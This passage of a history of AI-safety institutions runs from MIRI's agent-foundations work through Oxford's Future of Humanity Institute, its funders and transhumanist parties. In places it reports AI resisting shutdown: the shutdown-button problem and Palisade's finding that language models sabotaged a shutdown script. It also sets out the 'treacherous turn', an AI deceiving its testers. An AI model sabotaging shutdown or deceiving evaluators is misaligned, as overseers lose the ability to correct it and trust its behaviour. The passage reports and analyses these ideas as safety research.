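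Suppose the market always charges 15 cents for a claim that a particular digit of pi is a 7 when nobody has yet had time to calculate that digit. A trader can sell one share for each new digit and will have to pay out $1 on about one share in ten. It therefore makes an average of 5 cents per share, or $50,000 after a million digits, and its gains keep growing. If the price stays at 5 cents, the trader can profit by buying instead. To satisfy the criterion, the price must settle at about 10 cents and move to zero or $1 only once someone can calculate the digit. This assumes that no efficient program can find a pattern in the digits, which mathematicians believe but have not proved.

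The main theorem is that an algorithm can meet this standard. The algorithm lists all the efficient traders and combines them into one "supertrader", adding more each day. It then sets prices at which the supertrader gains nothing by trading, so no trader on the list can exploit the market for ever. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the work, describes several other desirable consequences of the criterion. It reports that such a market, which it calls a logical inductor, learns to predict patterns in mathematics before the theorem prover confirms them. The logical inductor also comes to trust its own reasoning strongly, which Löb's theorem prevents in a reasoner that accepts only proofs.

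The algorithm is useless as software because it must track an ever-growing number of traders and find prices that none of them can exploit. Its guarantees also apply only in the long run. The market would still satisfy the criterion if someone replaced the first thousand days of prices with random numbers, so a user who needs an answer on day 500 can't be sure it is any good.

### Corrigibility and functional decision theory

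A corrigible machine would let its programmers correct it or switch it off. In "Corrigibility" (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong studied the simple case of a machine with a shutdown button. If the machine values finishing its task at 100 points and shutting down at zero, it will stop people from pressing the button. If shutting down is worth 150 points, it will try to get someone to press it. Armstrong proposed adding just enough points for shutdown to make the two outcomes equally good, so that the machine has no reason to seek or avoid either. But then it also has no reason to keep the button working, and might cut the wire to save a little electricity, so the paper left the problem open.

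Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares presented under that name in 2017, is about how an agent should choose when others can predict or copy its reasoning. Suppose a program plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Under standard causal reasoning, the program should defect because its choice cannot physically affect its copy, and both get $1. Under functional decision theory, the program considers what would follow if its decision procedure gave a particular output everywhere it runs. The copy runs the same procedure, so both get $2 if the program cooperates and $1 if it defects. But the procedure has only one real output, so comparing the options requires reasoning about a fixed calculation coming out differently, rather like working out what else would be true if 7 × 8 were 54. No general method exists for this. It is also unclear how the program should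 treat an opponent that is only similar, such as one that makes the same choice 98% of the time.

### The verdict of outside reviewers

Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Holden Karnofsky then ran, reviewed this research in 2016. It asked MIRI for its five best results from the previous 18 months and had four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, assess them. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed some of the work. Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

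Most reviewers found the work technically difficult but unimpressive, with the clear exception of one paper on software that reasons about its own proofs. The advisers compared the total output to what a clever but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and instead gave $500,000. Its reasons for making the smaller grant included doubt about its own judgement, MIRI's early work on the problem of giving machines good goals, and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. However, it thought MIRI's manner had put some mainstream researchers off the subject.

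MIRI (2016) welcomed the grant as its largest so far. Before the review, it had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made real progress, unless they had much more time to discuss the work. If that is right, the poor reviews are weak evidence about the quality of the research, but nobody outside a small circle could confirm MIRI's own, higher opinion of it either. The review was also limited because only Dewey and Christiano assessed logical induction, which MIRI thought was its best recent result but which was still unpublished and confidential.

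The grants then grew. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* announced $3.75 million over three years. One reason for the increase was a machine-learning researcher's very favourable review of logical induction. In February 2019 Open Philanthropy added $2,652,500 over two years, but it described the arguments for and against funding MIRI in much the same way as before, so the larger sums are not good evidence that it had come to accept the whole agenda. MIRI's spending rose from $1.65 million in 2015 to about $7.4 million in 2020.

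### Private research, 2017 to 2020

MIRI had already begun to widen its research by then. In *New paper* (2016), MIRI announced a second agenda, on machine learning, that was to take about half of its research time. Early in 2017 it started another programme, which soon became its main one. Its researchers wanted a new basis for powerful AI to replace gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network by repeatedly making small changes that reduce its errors. They hoped for systems whose workings people could understand from the start. They wrote much of their software in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians.

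In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Soares explained that most new results would stay inside the organisation unless someone made a specific case for releasing them. He gave several reasons:

- MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time.
- Its insights might help others to build more powerful AI. A better theory of AI goals might be as harmless as a method for tracking rounding errors, which makes no computer faster. It might also be like probability theory, which helped people to invent machine learning.
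- Researchers thought more freely when they did not have to consider the dangers of each idea before sharing it with colleagues.

He admitted that the policy would make it harder to recruit people, raise money and get outside criticism. He argued that early ideas need not circulate, citing Michael Faraday, whose long notes on electricity James Clerk Maxwell later turned into a few equations. The example weakens his argument, since Maxwell could build on Faraday's experiments only because Faraday had published them.

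The policy also kept readers from checking MIRI's claims of progress. In 2018, Soares wrote that he had found a solution to the original version of the problem of trusting successors, and that a paper would appear "soon. Or, at least, eventually". He added that he was not spending much time on papers.

The programme ended two years later. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether to blame the theory, the difficulty of the subject or MIRI's execution. Other researchers had even less information, so they could learn little from the failure.

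Soares was writing only about the research that began in 2017. Work on agent foundations continued, and MIRI named two pieces of it as its most interesting public research of 2020. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and the world. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of reasoning when every hypothesis under consideration may be false.

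### Whether the work applies to neural networks

Open Philanthropy's advisers had doubted that agent foundations would help with deep learning, which has since become the main route to powerful AI. Engineers train a neural network by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well. Unlike FairBot, the network does not choose its actions by searching for proofs, and it does not contain a written list of values to which someone could add Armstrong's extra points.

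Soares wrote in 2018 that logical induction and functional decision theory were of no use to people in machine learning and were not meant to be. The aim was "deconfusion", his term for becoming able to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He also argued that trained systems make the need for clear concepts greater. Evolution selected people for having children, yet people invented birth control. A network might likewise score well in training while acquiring some other goal, and without a good theory of goals its designers might not notice.

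If Soares is right, ideas from agent foundations should help people who study neural networks. The chess program AlphaZero offers some support. It taught itself to play with a neural network, but it still searches a tree of possible moves, as Shannon proposed and the programs of the 1950s did. Language models are evidence against his view, because they learned to write and reason before anyone had a theory of how to make a machine do either.

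The shutdown problem gives a more direct test. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that several language models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their tasks. MIRI had described this danger ten years earlier, when many researchers considered it fanciful. The likely cause, though, was training that rewarded the models for completing tasks, and the obvious remedies are better training and clearer instructions. The finding therefore supports MIRI's choice of problem, but it doesn't show that MIRI's mathematics helps to solve it.

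Soares and Yudkowsky eventually reached the same practical conclusion as their critics, for a different reason. They still thought the problems were important, but believed AI was advancing too quickly for such research to produce results in time. MIRI (2024) announced that in 2023 it had made policy and public persuasion its main work. It considered keeping its agent foundations team as a semi-independent group, but decided against it and parted with the team at the end of June 2024.

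### What lasted

The word "alignment" has spread furthest. Soares and Fallenstein described a smarter-than-human system as "aligned with human interests" if it reliably pursued good goals. Four years later, DeepMind's *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) discussed "the agent alignment problem" and cited Soares and Fallenstein. MIRI shares the credit with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who was writing about "value alignment" at about the same time and had many more readers in mainstream AI.

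Others also took up MIRI's problems. "Corrigibility" is now a common term in AI safety research. The inner alignment problem, the danger that a network might acquire a different goal from the one its designers trained it for, got its name from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, including Garrabrant. Hubinger joined MIRI that year and later led research at the AI company Anthropic. Unlike most of MIRI's earlier work, the paper was about systems produced by training, and it has probably influenced research on neural networks more than any of MIRI's theorems.

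MIRI spent part of its money on training. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* (2018) records a $150,000 grant for programmers who wanted to move into AI safety, and MIRI also ran summer fellowships and workshops. Christiano, who worked on FairBot as an outside collaborator, became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. Buck Shlegeris went from MIRI to Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control untrustworthy AI. Both men might have entered the field anyway, but MIRI was one of very few places working on these questions full-time in the early 2010s.

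Agent foundations has continued on a small scale without MIRI. Abram Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote that he had been unemployed for just over a month and had not yet found funding for his research. ALTER (2024), an Israeli non-profit, reported that others were still working on infra-Bayesianism. It hoped that a new British government programme would fund mathematical work on AI. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) builds on logical induction, which it calls the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty.

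Some of the newest work is on FairBot. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives a new proof of its cooperation from Löb's theorem, as part of research on AI agents that adapt to one another's strategies. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey inviting mathematicians into the field, presents the same result as a surprising answer to the question of when AI agents will cooperate. It also reports that Duclaux and colleagues have checked this kind of cooperation by computer. Their check makes an error in the mathematics very unlikely, but nobody has yet built commercial AI agents that can prove such things about each other.

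## University institutes, conferences and grants, 2005 to 2024

MIRI worked outside universities and persuaded few of the people who build AI. Others with similar worries did better by setting up institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, holding invitation-only conferences and paying established scientists to study the problem. Members of the same circle also put early money into companies that now compete to build the most powerful AI, so some critics think they increased the danger.

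### The Future of Humanity Institute

Nick Bostrom was a young researcher in Oxford's philosophy faculty when he met James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had turned to writing about the future. According to the journalist Ough's 2024 history, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Martin gave the university more than £70 million in 2005, its largest gift up to then. A small part of it paid for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), at first for three years. Anders Sandberg, whom Bostrom knew from the extropians' email list, joined in 2006 and stayed until the institute closed. Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) is an insiders' history, which he admits is not impartial.

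FHI's first big project, funded by the European Union, studied the ethics of improving human memory and concentration. FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they sometimes took on less relevant work for the money. The reinsurance company Amlin, for example, later paid them to study whether insurers that rely on the same catastrophe models might fail together. By about 2010 FHI's staff had decided that human enhancement would matter much less in the coming years than AI and global catastrophes, and most of them stopped working on it. They changed subject for this practical reason, not because FHI's founders had given up transhumanism.

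FHI's researchers did not have to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in journals. Most had contracts of two or three years, and FHI offered an extension to only about 30% of them. Sandberg thinks these short contracts let Bostrom take a chance on unusual people in a university where dismissing anyone is nearly impossible. At its peak, just before the pandemic, the institute had about 40 staff. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg suggests that its role as a meeting place was easy to overlook. Some early examples support this. In November 2006 FHI started Overcoming Bias, the blog from which LessWrong grew, and in 2008 it invited Eliezer Yudkowsky to speak at a conference on global catastrophic risk.

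### *Superintelligence*

In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk in general. The chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published in 2014. Its core is the Singularity Institute's argument that a very capable machine might pursue harmful goals and resist correction. Bostrom had published the main theses in an academic journal in 2012, and in the book he added a careful survey of how superintelligence might arise, how fast, and what people could do about it.

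He also explained why good behaviour in tests might prove nothing, a problem he called "the treacherous turn". Suppose a company tests an AI 1,000 times before letting it run a bank. A machine with good goals would pass every test, but so would one that planned to take the bank's money for its own purposes, because it would know that failing would get it shut down. The company therefore can't tell from the results which machine it has. The argument assumes that the bad machine is already good enough at deception never to make a mistake. If machines learn to deceive gradually, engineers will catch the clumsy ones first and be warned.

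Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) became a bestseller. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, and Sam Altman, who later co-founded OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. Bostrom's institution, publisher and tone made the book easier to take seriously than a self-taught writer's blog posts. The timing was also lucky. Neural networks had started to improve quickly in 2012, and Google bought the AI company DeepMind a few months before the book came out, so many readers were already wondering where AI was heading. The book gave them terms for discussing the question, but it probably would have reached far fewer people in 2004.

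In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked AI experts when machines would reach human-level intelligence. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Fewer than a third replied, and people who find the question silly were probably less likely to answer. Sandberg concludes from this and later surveys that experts disagree and that there is good reason to doubt their forecasts.

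Some of the best criticism came from people who accepted that superintelligence was possible. Eric Drexler, who joined FHI in 2011 and was a colleague of Bostrom's there, argued in 2019 that companies would find it more useful to build many specialised AI services than a single agent with its own goals. Holden Karnofsky had earlier made a similar case for building AI as tools.

Pueyo, an ecologist in Barcelona, noted in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018) that recognised scholars and industry leaders now took superintelligence seriously, but objected that they treated it as a technical problem rather than a political one. He asked what would happen if engineers solved the technical problem and companies in a barely regulated market used obedient superintelligences. A firm can reinvest the income it has left after paying wages, dividends and taxes and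 replacing worn-out equipment. Firms that keep more grow faster and replace the others, so competition pushes wages, dividends and taxes towards zero. Even shareholders eventually lose, because a firm that pays them nothing will outgrow one that pays them. His scenario depends on governments never intervening, but he shows that a machine can do exactly what its owner wants and still contribute to a disaster.

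### Advice to governments and new organisations

FHI also advised governments. Eight of its researchers presented to the UK parliament, and Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee in 2015. In 2018 FHI and several other organisations published a report on criminal and military misuse of AI. That year FHI also published a study by Jeffrey Ding that corrected common American beliefs about China's AI programme. In 2020 its staff set up a pandemic forecasting site, which reached 10,000 users a day, and did analysis for several governments. The following year they helped write *Future Proof*, a report on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks, which a government minister mentioned favourably in a speech.

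These are mostly signs of attention. The most famous one, Boris Johnson's 2021 speech to the UN General Assembly, shows how loosely a politician can use an idea. Johnson quoted the FHI philosopher Toby Ord, who compares humanity to a reckless teenager in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk. Johnson used the comparison to call for action on climate change, whereas Ord considers AI a much greater threat to humanity's survival.

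FHI had a more lasting effect through the people it trained and the groups they started. The political scientist Allan Dafoe set up its AI governance programme in 2017. The programme became the institute's largest team, and in 2021 it left Oxford to escape the university's rules, becoming the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Katja Grace and others began the project that became AI Impacts, which gathers experts' views on what to expect from AI. Owain Evans helped create a widely used test of whether language models' answers are truthful. Jan Leike went on to help develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and later worked at OpenAI and Anthropic.

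In its closing message, quoted in BioEdge's *Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute shuts its doors*, FHI said that AI companies and government agencies now pursue topics that once barely survived in one philosophy department. That is true, but most of them would have taken up AI safety anyway after 2022, when ChatGPT made the subject hard to avoid. The stronger case for FHI's influence is that these organisations could then hire people who had already studied the subject for years.

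### Two accounts of the closure

Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024. In Sandberg's account, the philosophy faculty slowly suffocated it. His colleagues invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails they had to read and write to spend one small grant that the university had already approved. In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising, which left much of the largest grant in the faculty's history, £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy, unspent. Jan Kulveit, who led the pandemic forecasting, had an offer of money to extend it worldwide, but the university's rules made the grant too difficult to accept. Promising junior researchers left, and in late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts.

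Oxford has said little in public except that it regularly reviews how it organises research. Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was that it lacked the administrative capacity to manage FHI. Ough also found people who blamed the institute for its own troubles. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator there, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff used the wrong email system and travelled without risk assessments, and the faculty once ended up paying the monthly bill for a visitor's forgotten SIM card. More seriously, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. He wrote in his resignation letter, which reached the faculty, that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university.

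In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email to the extropians' list in which he had claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Some of his staff thought the apology insensitive. Oxford suspended him, investigated, and told him in August that it did not consider him a racist. Bostrom says the university told him the email had nothing to do with the institute's closure.

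The email can't have started the decline, since the hiring freeze came more than two years earlier. The other two explanations fit together quite well. Sandberg concedes that FHI did not invest enough in university politics and made serious mistakes in dealing with other departments. An institute with more staff than its parent faculty, most of them not philosophers, would have strained relations with that faculty even under a tactful director. The Global Priorities Institute, which studied similar questions in the same faculty but did more conventional academic work, stayed open after FHI closed. This suggests that the faculty objected more to how FHI worked than to its subject.

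### The Cambridge centre

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, told the South China Morning Post that the main threats to human survival "now come from people, not from nature". The founders announced the centre before it had offices or long-term funding. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was still at FHI, did much of the work of setting it up and became its first executive director.

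The centre covers pandemics, climate and nuclear war as well as AI. It has received smaller private grants than FHI. The Future of Life Institute recommended a $1 million grant to Cambridge for the centre, and had earlier enabled it to pay a director, the historian Matthew Connelly, for five years from July 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Tallinn's money, had given it a little over $200,000 by June 2022, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. The centre is still open, and in May 2026 the University of Cambridge named S.M. Amadae as the centre's new director in a notice about an open course on nuclear weapons.

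### Puerto Rico and Asilomar

In March 2014 Tallinn co-founded a second organisation, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), with the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the machine-learning researcher Viktoriya Krakovna and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark. FHI mainly produced research, whereas FLI's first achievement was to bring together people who had ignored or mocked AI risk.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a private conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers, company leaders and people who worried about superintelligence. The conference led to an open letter and a list of research problems. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) reports that more than 8,000 people signed the letter. It asked for research to make AI robust and beneficial and did not mention extinction, so a researcher who thought Bostrom was wrong could sign it comfortably. The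 signatures therefore show that it had become respectable to talk about safety in AI, but not how many signatories expected a catastrophe.

Days later Musk promised FLI $10 million for research. FLI spent about $7 million of it, plus some money from Open Philanthropy, on a first round of 37 projects. FHI's researchers received $1.8 million, about a quarter of the total, and MIRI received a small share. Most of the other projects were at universities, and many dealt with ordinary engineering questions such as how to tell when a system is about to fail. The 2015 grants gave computer scientists one of their first chances to work on AI safety with a grant that colleagues would recognise.

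FLI held a larger meeting at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. Participants discussed a long list of draft principles, and FLI kept only the 23 that had at least 90% support. Under these principles, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and superintelligence should serve widely shared ideals and all of humanity, not one state or organisation. Several thousand AI researchers signed the principles, including Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, who rejects the idea that AI might wipe people out.

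Other groups published more than a dozen sets of principles in the next few years, and California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar list in 2018. Neither the principles nor the endorsement was binding. A company could promise not to cut corners and be the only judge of whether it had kept that promise. Belfield sees more influence, arguing that the events of 2015 shaped how later national strategies described the problem. He worked at the Cambridge centre and was close to the people he was assessing, but the order of events supports his argument.

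### The funders

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has been the largest regular funder of AI-risk work. It spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By July 2022 it had given FHI alone more than $20 million, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute*. Before 2016, FHI got about 60% of its money from the Oxford Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors.

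Nobody publishes complete accounts for the field. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that global spending on reducing catastrophic risks from AI was about $50 million in 2020. The table gives some of the largest known sums. Some are multi-year pledges and others are a single year's spending, so their total would be misleading.

| Year | Funder | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Elon Musk | FLI, mainly for research grants | $10m |
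| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.6m |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30m over three years |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | FHI | £1.6m |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | FHI | £13.3m, much of it unspent |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | $55m over five years |
| 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | FLI | $665.8m in cryptocurrency |
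| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | 262 grants and investments, not only in AI | $132m by the end of June |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | AI safety groups | About $46m |
| 2023 | Jaan Tallinn | Mostly existential-risk groups | $44m |
| 2024 | Jaan Tallinn | Mostly existential-risk groups | $51m |

Buterin, who invented the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave FLI tokens that the makers of another currency had sent him unasked. The $665.8 million value of the gift is more than FLI's recorded revenue for 2021, probably because the price of the tokens kept changing. In July 2021, FLI announced a $25 million grant programme. Politico reported in 2024 that most of the $379 million FLI recorded as spending in 2022 went to related organisations with the same leaders, so outside researchers received far less than that total.

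Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who owned the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022. Staff from FHI and neighbouring organisations spent that summer flying between Oxford and the Bahamas, where he lived. FTX collapsed in November because Bankman-Fried had been taking its customers' money, and the fund's staff resigned. Some groups never received grants they had planned around, while others faced demands to return money they had spent. The Alignment Research Center, from which the testing organisation METR later separated, said it would return $1.25 million. The collapse also left the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

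### An epistemic community

Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. The usual example is the scientists who shaped the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Belfield applied the idea to AI researchers in general, including those who campaigned against autonomous weapons. He thought they had succeeded partly because they were cohesive and acted early, while governments were still unsure what to think.

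Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues applied the same idea more critically in *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety* (2023), a study of the part of the field that grew out of effective altruism and existential-risk research. They found that four of its activities reinforce one another: online forums and careers advice, forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, safety research, and essay contests with cash prizes. A student might read about AI risk on a forum, get advice from 80,000 Hours to work on it, win a prize for an essay on AI timelines, and then take a job with a group funded by the same donor as the prize. At each step, the people judging the student's work already share the basic assumptions, which members then carry into companies, universities and government.

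The study describes well how the field recruits, and readers can check it because the forums and contests are public. It can't show that the field's conclusions are wrong, because climate scientists also train their own successors, review one another's papers and warn of disaster. The study was qualitative and had no comparison group, so it also does not show whether AI safety is more closed than other young fields. In a network study, Roytburg and Miller found that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety specialists, and the corresponding figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%. By that measure, AI safety is only slightly more insular than its critics.

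*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) builds on Ahmed's work by counting 69,290 conference papers. Safety research grew from 0.5% of them in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics. Harms that affect society directly were mentioned in 11% of safety papers, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Part of this gap comes from the method, which put each paper in a single category and defined research on discrimination as ethics, so a paper mainly about racial bias could hardly count as safety. The growth in safety research is harder to attribute to the method, and it shows how much the field has expanded since FHI's staff had to do insurance research to pay their salaries.

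### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of the Cambridge centre made a related criticism from inside the institutes in *Democratising Risk*, published in December 2021. They wanted more research on global catastrophes but objected to what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism with the beliefs that the total amount of happiness is what matters and that the far future matters most.

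Cremer and Kemp's objection starts with the definition of existential risk, which includes the permanent loss of humanity's prospects as well as extinction. For Bostrom, those prospects include settling space and creating vast numbers of happy minds. If humanity chose to stay on Earth and lived there in peace for a million years, most people would call it a success, but under Bostrom's definition it could be a catastrophe on the same scale as extinction. Cremer and Kemp thought this definition lets a small group's ideals pass for a neutral measure of danger.

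Cremer and Kemp also feared that governments might use the argument that trillions of future lives are at stake to make almost any emergency measure seem justified. In a 2019 paper Bostrom had considered whether the world might one day need constant surveillance of everyone to stop individuals from building weapons of mass destruction. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study extinction separately from their ideals about the future, borrow methods from established risk analysis, and let the public help decide which risks are acceptable. Cremer wrote that some colleagues had urged them not to publish, partly from fear that funders would punish them and their institutes.

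One reply is that concern about extinction doesn't depend on any of these beliefs. Ord argued in *The Precipice* that people could also care about it out of duty to earlier generations, or because everyone now alive would die. The blogger Scott Alexander argued similarly in 2022 that anyone who expects a disaster within decades needs no theory of the far future to want to prevent it. This defends concern about extinction, but it also supports Cremer and Kemp's proposal to keep the two subjects apart. Bostrom's defenders can add that he was weighing surveillance against a hypothetical weapon, not recommending it for the present.

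The demand for democracy is harder to settle. Voters can't judge every technical risk, and people not yet born can't vote. But a handful of donors don't represent future people either, and FTX's collapse eleven months after the paper appeared showed how much could go wrong when relying so heavily on one donor.

### The part they played in founding AI companies

The most serious charge against these networks is that they helped to create what they feared. Their links with three of the leading AI companies are easy to document:

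- DeepMind's founders approached the investor Peter Thiel through the 2010 Singularity Summit, and his fund invested about $2 million. Tallinn and Musk also invested early.
- OpenAI began in December 2015 with Musk and Altman, both admirers of *Superintelligence*, among its founders. Belfield lists it as one of the new groups that the AI community set up after Puerto Rico. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was nearly a quarter of the roughly $130 million in donations that OpenAI says it received.
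- Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first funding round of $124 million, in which Moskovitz also invested. FTX supplied $500 million of the $580 million in the second, so 71% of the first $704 million came from FTX.

In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up human-level AI, by interesting people in it and helping DeepMind get funding. The claim about DeepMind fits the record, though Altman may also have enjoyed teasing a critic. Silva and Oduro argue that fear of catastrophe drives people to build the technology first. Musk, for example, backed OpenAI largely because he feared that Google, which owned DeepMind, would control the most powerful AI.

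The early money probably mattered more to some companies than to others. Few investors in 2010 would listen to anyone who promised to build a general artificial intelligence, so DeepMind might have started later or smaller without Thiel's investment. OpenAI already had pledges of $1 billion when Open Philanthropy made its grant. Anthropic's founders were well-known researchers who could probably have raised money elsewhere, though perhaps not as much or on such easy terms.

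Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI money more to gain influence than to pay for research, and Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy's announcement of the grant disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, then a researcher at OpenAI. The disclosure was honest, but outsiders could reasonably question how independent the decision to fund OpenAI had been. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic.

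Defenders of such investments argue that other people would build powerful AI anyway, so it is better for cautious people to be among the leaders. As leaders, they could study the newest systems, show competitors that safety measures are affordable, and speak to governments with authority. Critics answer that every new company adds to the pressure on the rest.

FHI had studied this problem itself in *Racing to the Precipice*, in which Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that differ in skill and choose how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. They found that extra teams can increase the danger, especially when haste matters more than skill. Better information about rivals can also increase it, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to take fewer precautions.

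Suppose that a careless company is certain to build superintelligence first, with a 20% chance of causing a disaster. A careful company then joins the race. It has an even chance of winning and, if it wins, a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If the careless company responds by rushing, so that its risk rises to 25%, the overall risk is the average of 10% and 25%, or 17.5%, and the careful company has helped. If the careless company's risk rises to 35%, the overall risk is 22.5%, and the careful company should have stayed out. If it rises to 30%, the overall risk stays at 20%. Nobody can measure these numbers for real companies, and the founders of a new one have an interest in believing that their rival's risk will rise only a little.

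Events in 2023 provide some evidence on whether advocates can influence AI companies from inside. In November, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Two of the four directors who voted to remove him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. Toner and McCauley then left the board. Earlier that year, Tallinn had told the news site Semafor that his strategy of investing in AI companies to influence them had failed.

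The defence is stronger on research. Jan Leike, Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback to make machines follow human wishes, and it worked well enough that companies widely adopted it. It also made language models pleasant to use, which helped turn ChatGPT into a product with a hundred million users and drew far more money into the AI race.

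## Transhumanist parties, longevity lobbying and accelerationism, 2014 to 2026

Many of the best-known thinkers on human enhancement, including Bostrom and Yudkowsky, turned to AI, as did their donors. Some of those still committed to enhancement founded political parties. Others lobbied for easier access to treatments for ageing and hoped for sympathetic officials in government. Meanwhile, a group of engineers and investors revived the extropians' faith in markets and applied it to AI.

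### Transhumanist parties

Zoltan Istvan, an American journalist and novelist, announced in October 2014 that he would run for president in 2016 as the candidate of a new Transhumanist Party. His main aims were to have the government do all it could to end ageing and death, to make Americans keener on radical technology, and to set up safeguards against its dangers. He toured the country in a bus built to look like a coffin, which appealed to reporters. He was not on the ballot in any state, so supporters had to write in his name. Many states count write-in votes only for registered candidates, so there is no reliable total.

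In 2018 Istvan ran for governor of California as a Libertarian and got about 14,000 votes, or 0.2%. He entered the Republican presidential primaries in 2020, and by 2025 he was running for governor again, as a Democrat. He seems to have decided that running under an existing party's label was more useful than running under his own party's.

Gennady Stolyarov II took over the Transhumanist Party in 2016. It stands for life extension, politics based on reason and science, and the reduction of existential risk. By November 2019 it claimed 880 members, far fewer than the roughly 70,000 voters a new party must register to appear on the ballot in California alone.

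Proportional voting makes it easier for small movements to win seats, but the best-known European success did not depend on transhumanist votes. Giuseppe Vatinno, whom the press called the first transhumanist member of a parliament, entered the Italian Chamber of Deputies in 2012 when he took over a vacant seat for Italy of Values, an anti-corruption party. Italians then voted for party lists and could not choose between the candidates on them, so voters had not elected him for his views on human enhancement. He left at the next election in early 2013 without having passed any transhumanist law.

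### From transforming humanity to treating ageing

Other activists campaigned for longer life and dropped the rest of the transhumanist programme. In 2012 Russian campaigners began organising a Longevity Party. Its co-founder Maria Konovalenko called it "100% transhumanist", but its name mentioned only longevity, the part that most voters might want. In Germany, the Party for Health Research campaigned only for more public money for research on the diseases of old age. It won about 70,000 votes in the 2019 European election, which was only 0.2% but far more than any openly transhumanist party had won.

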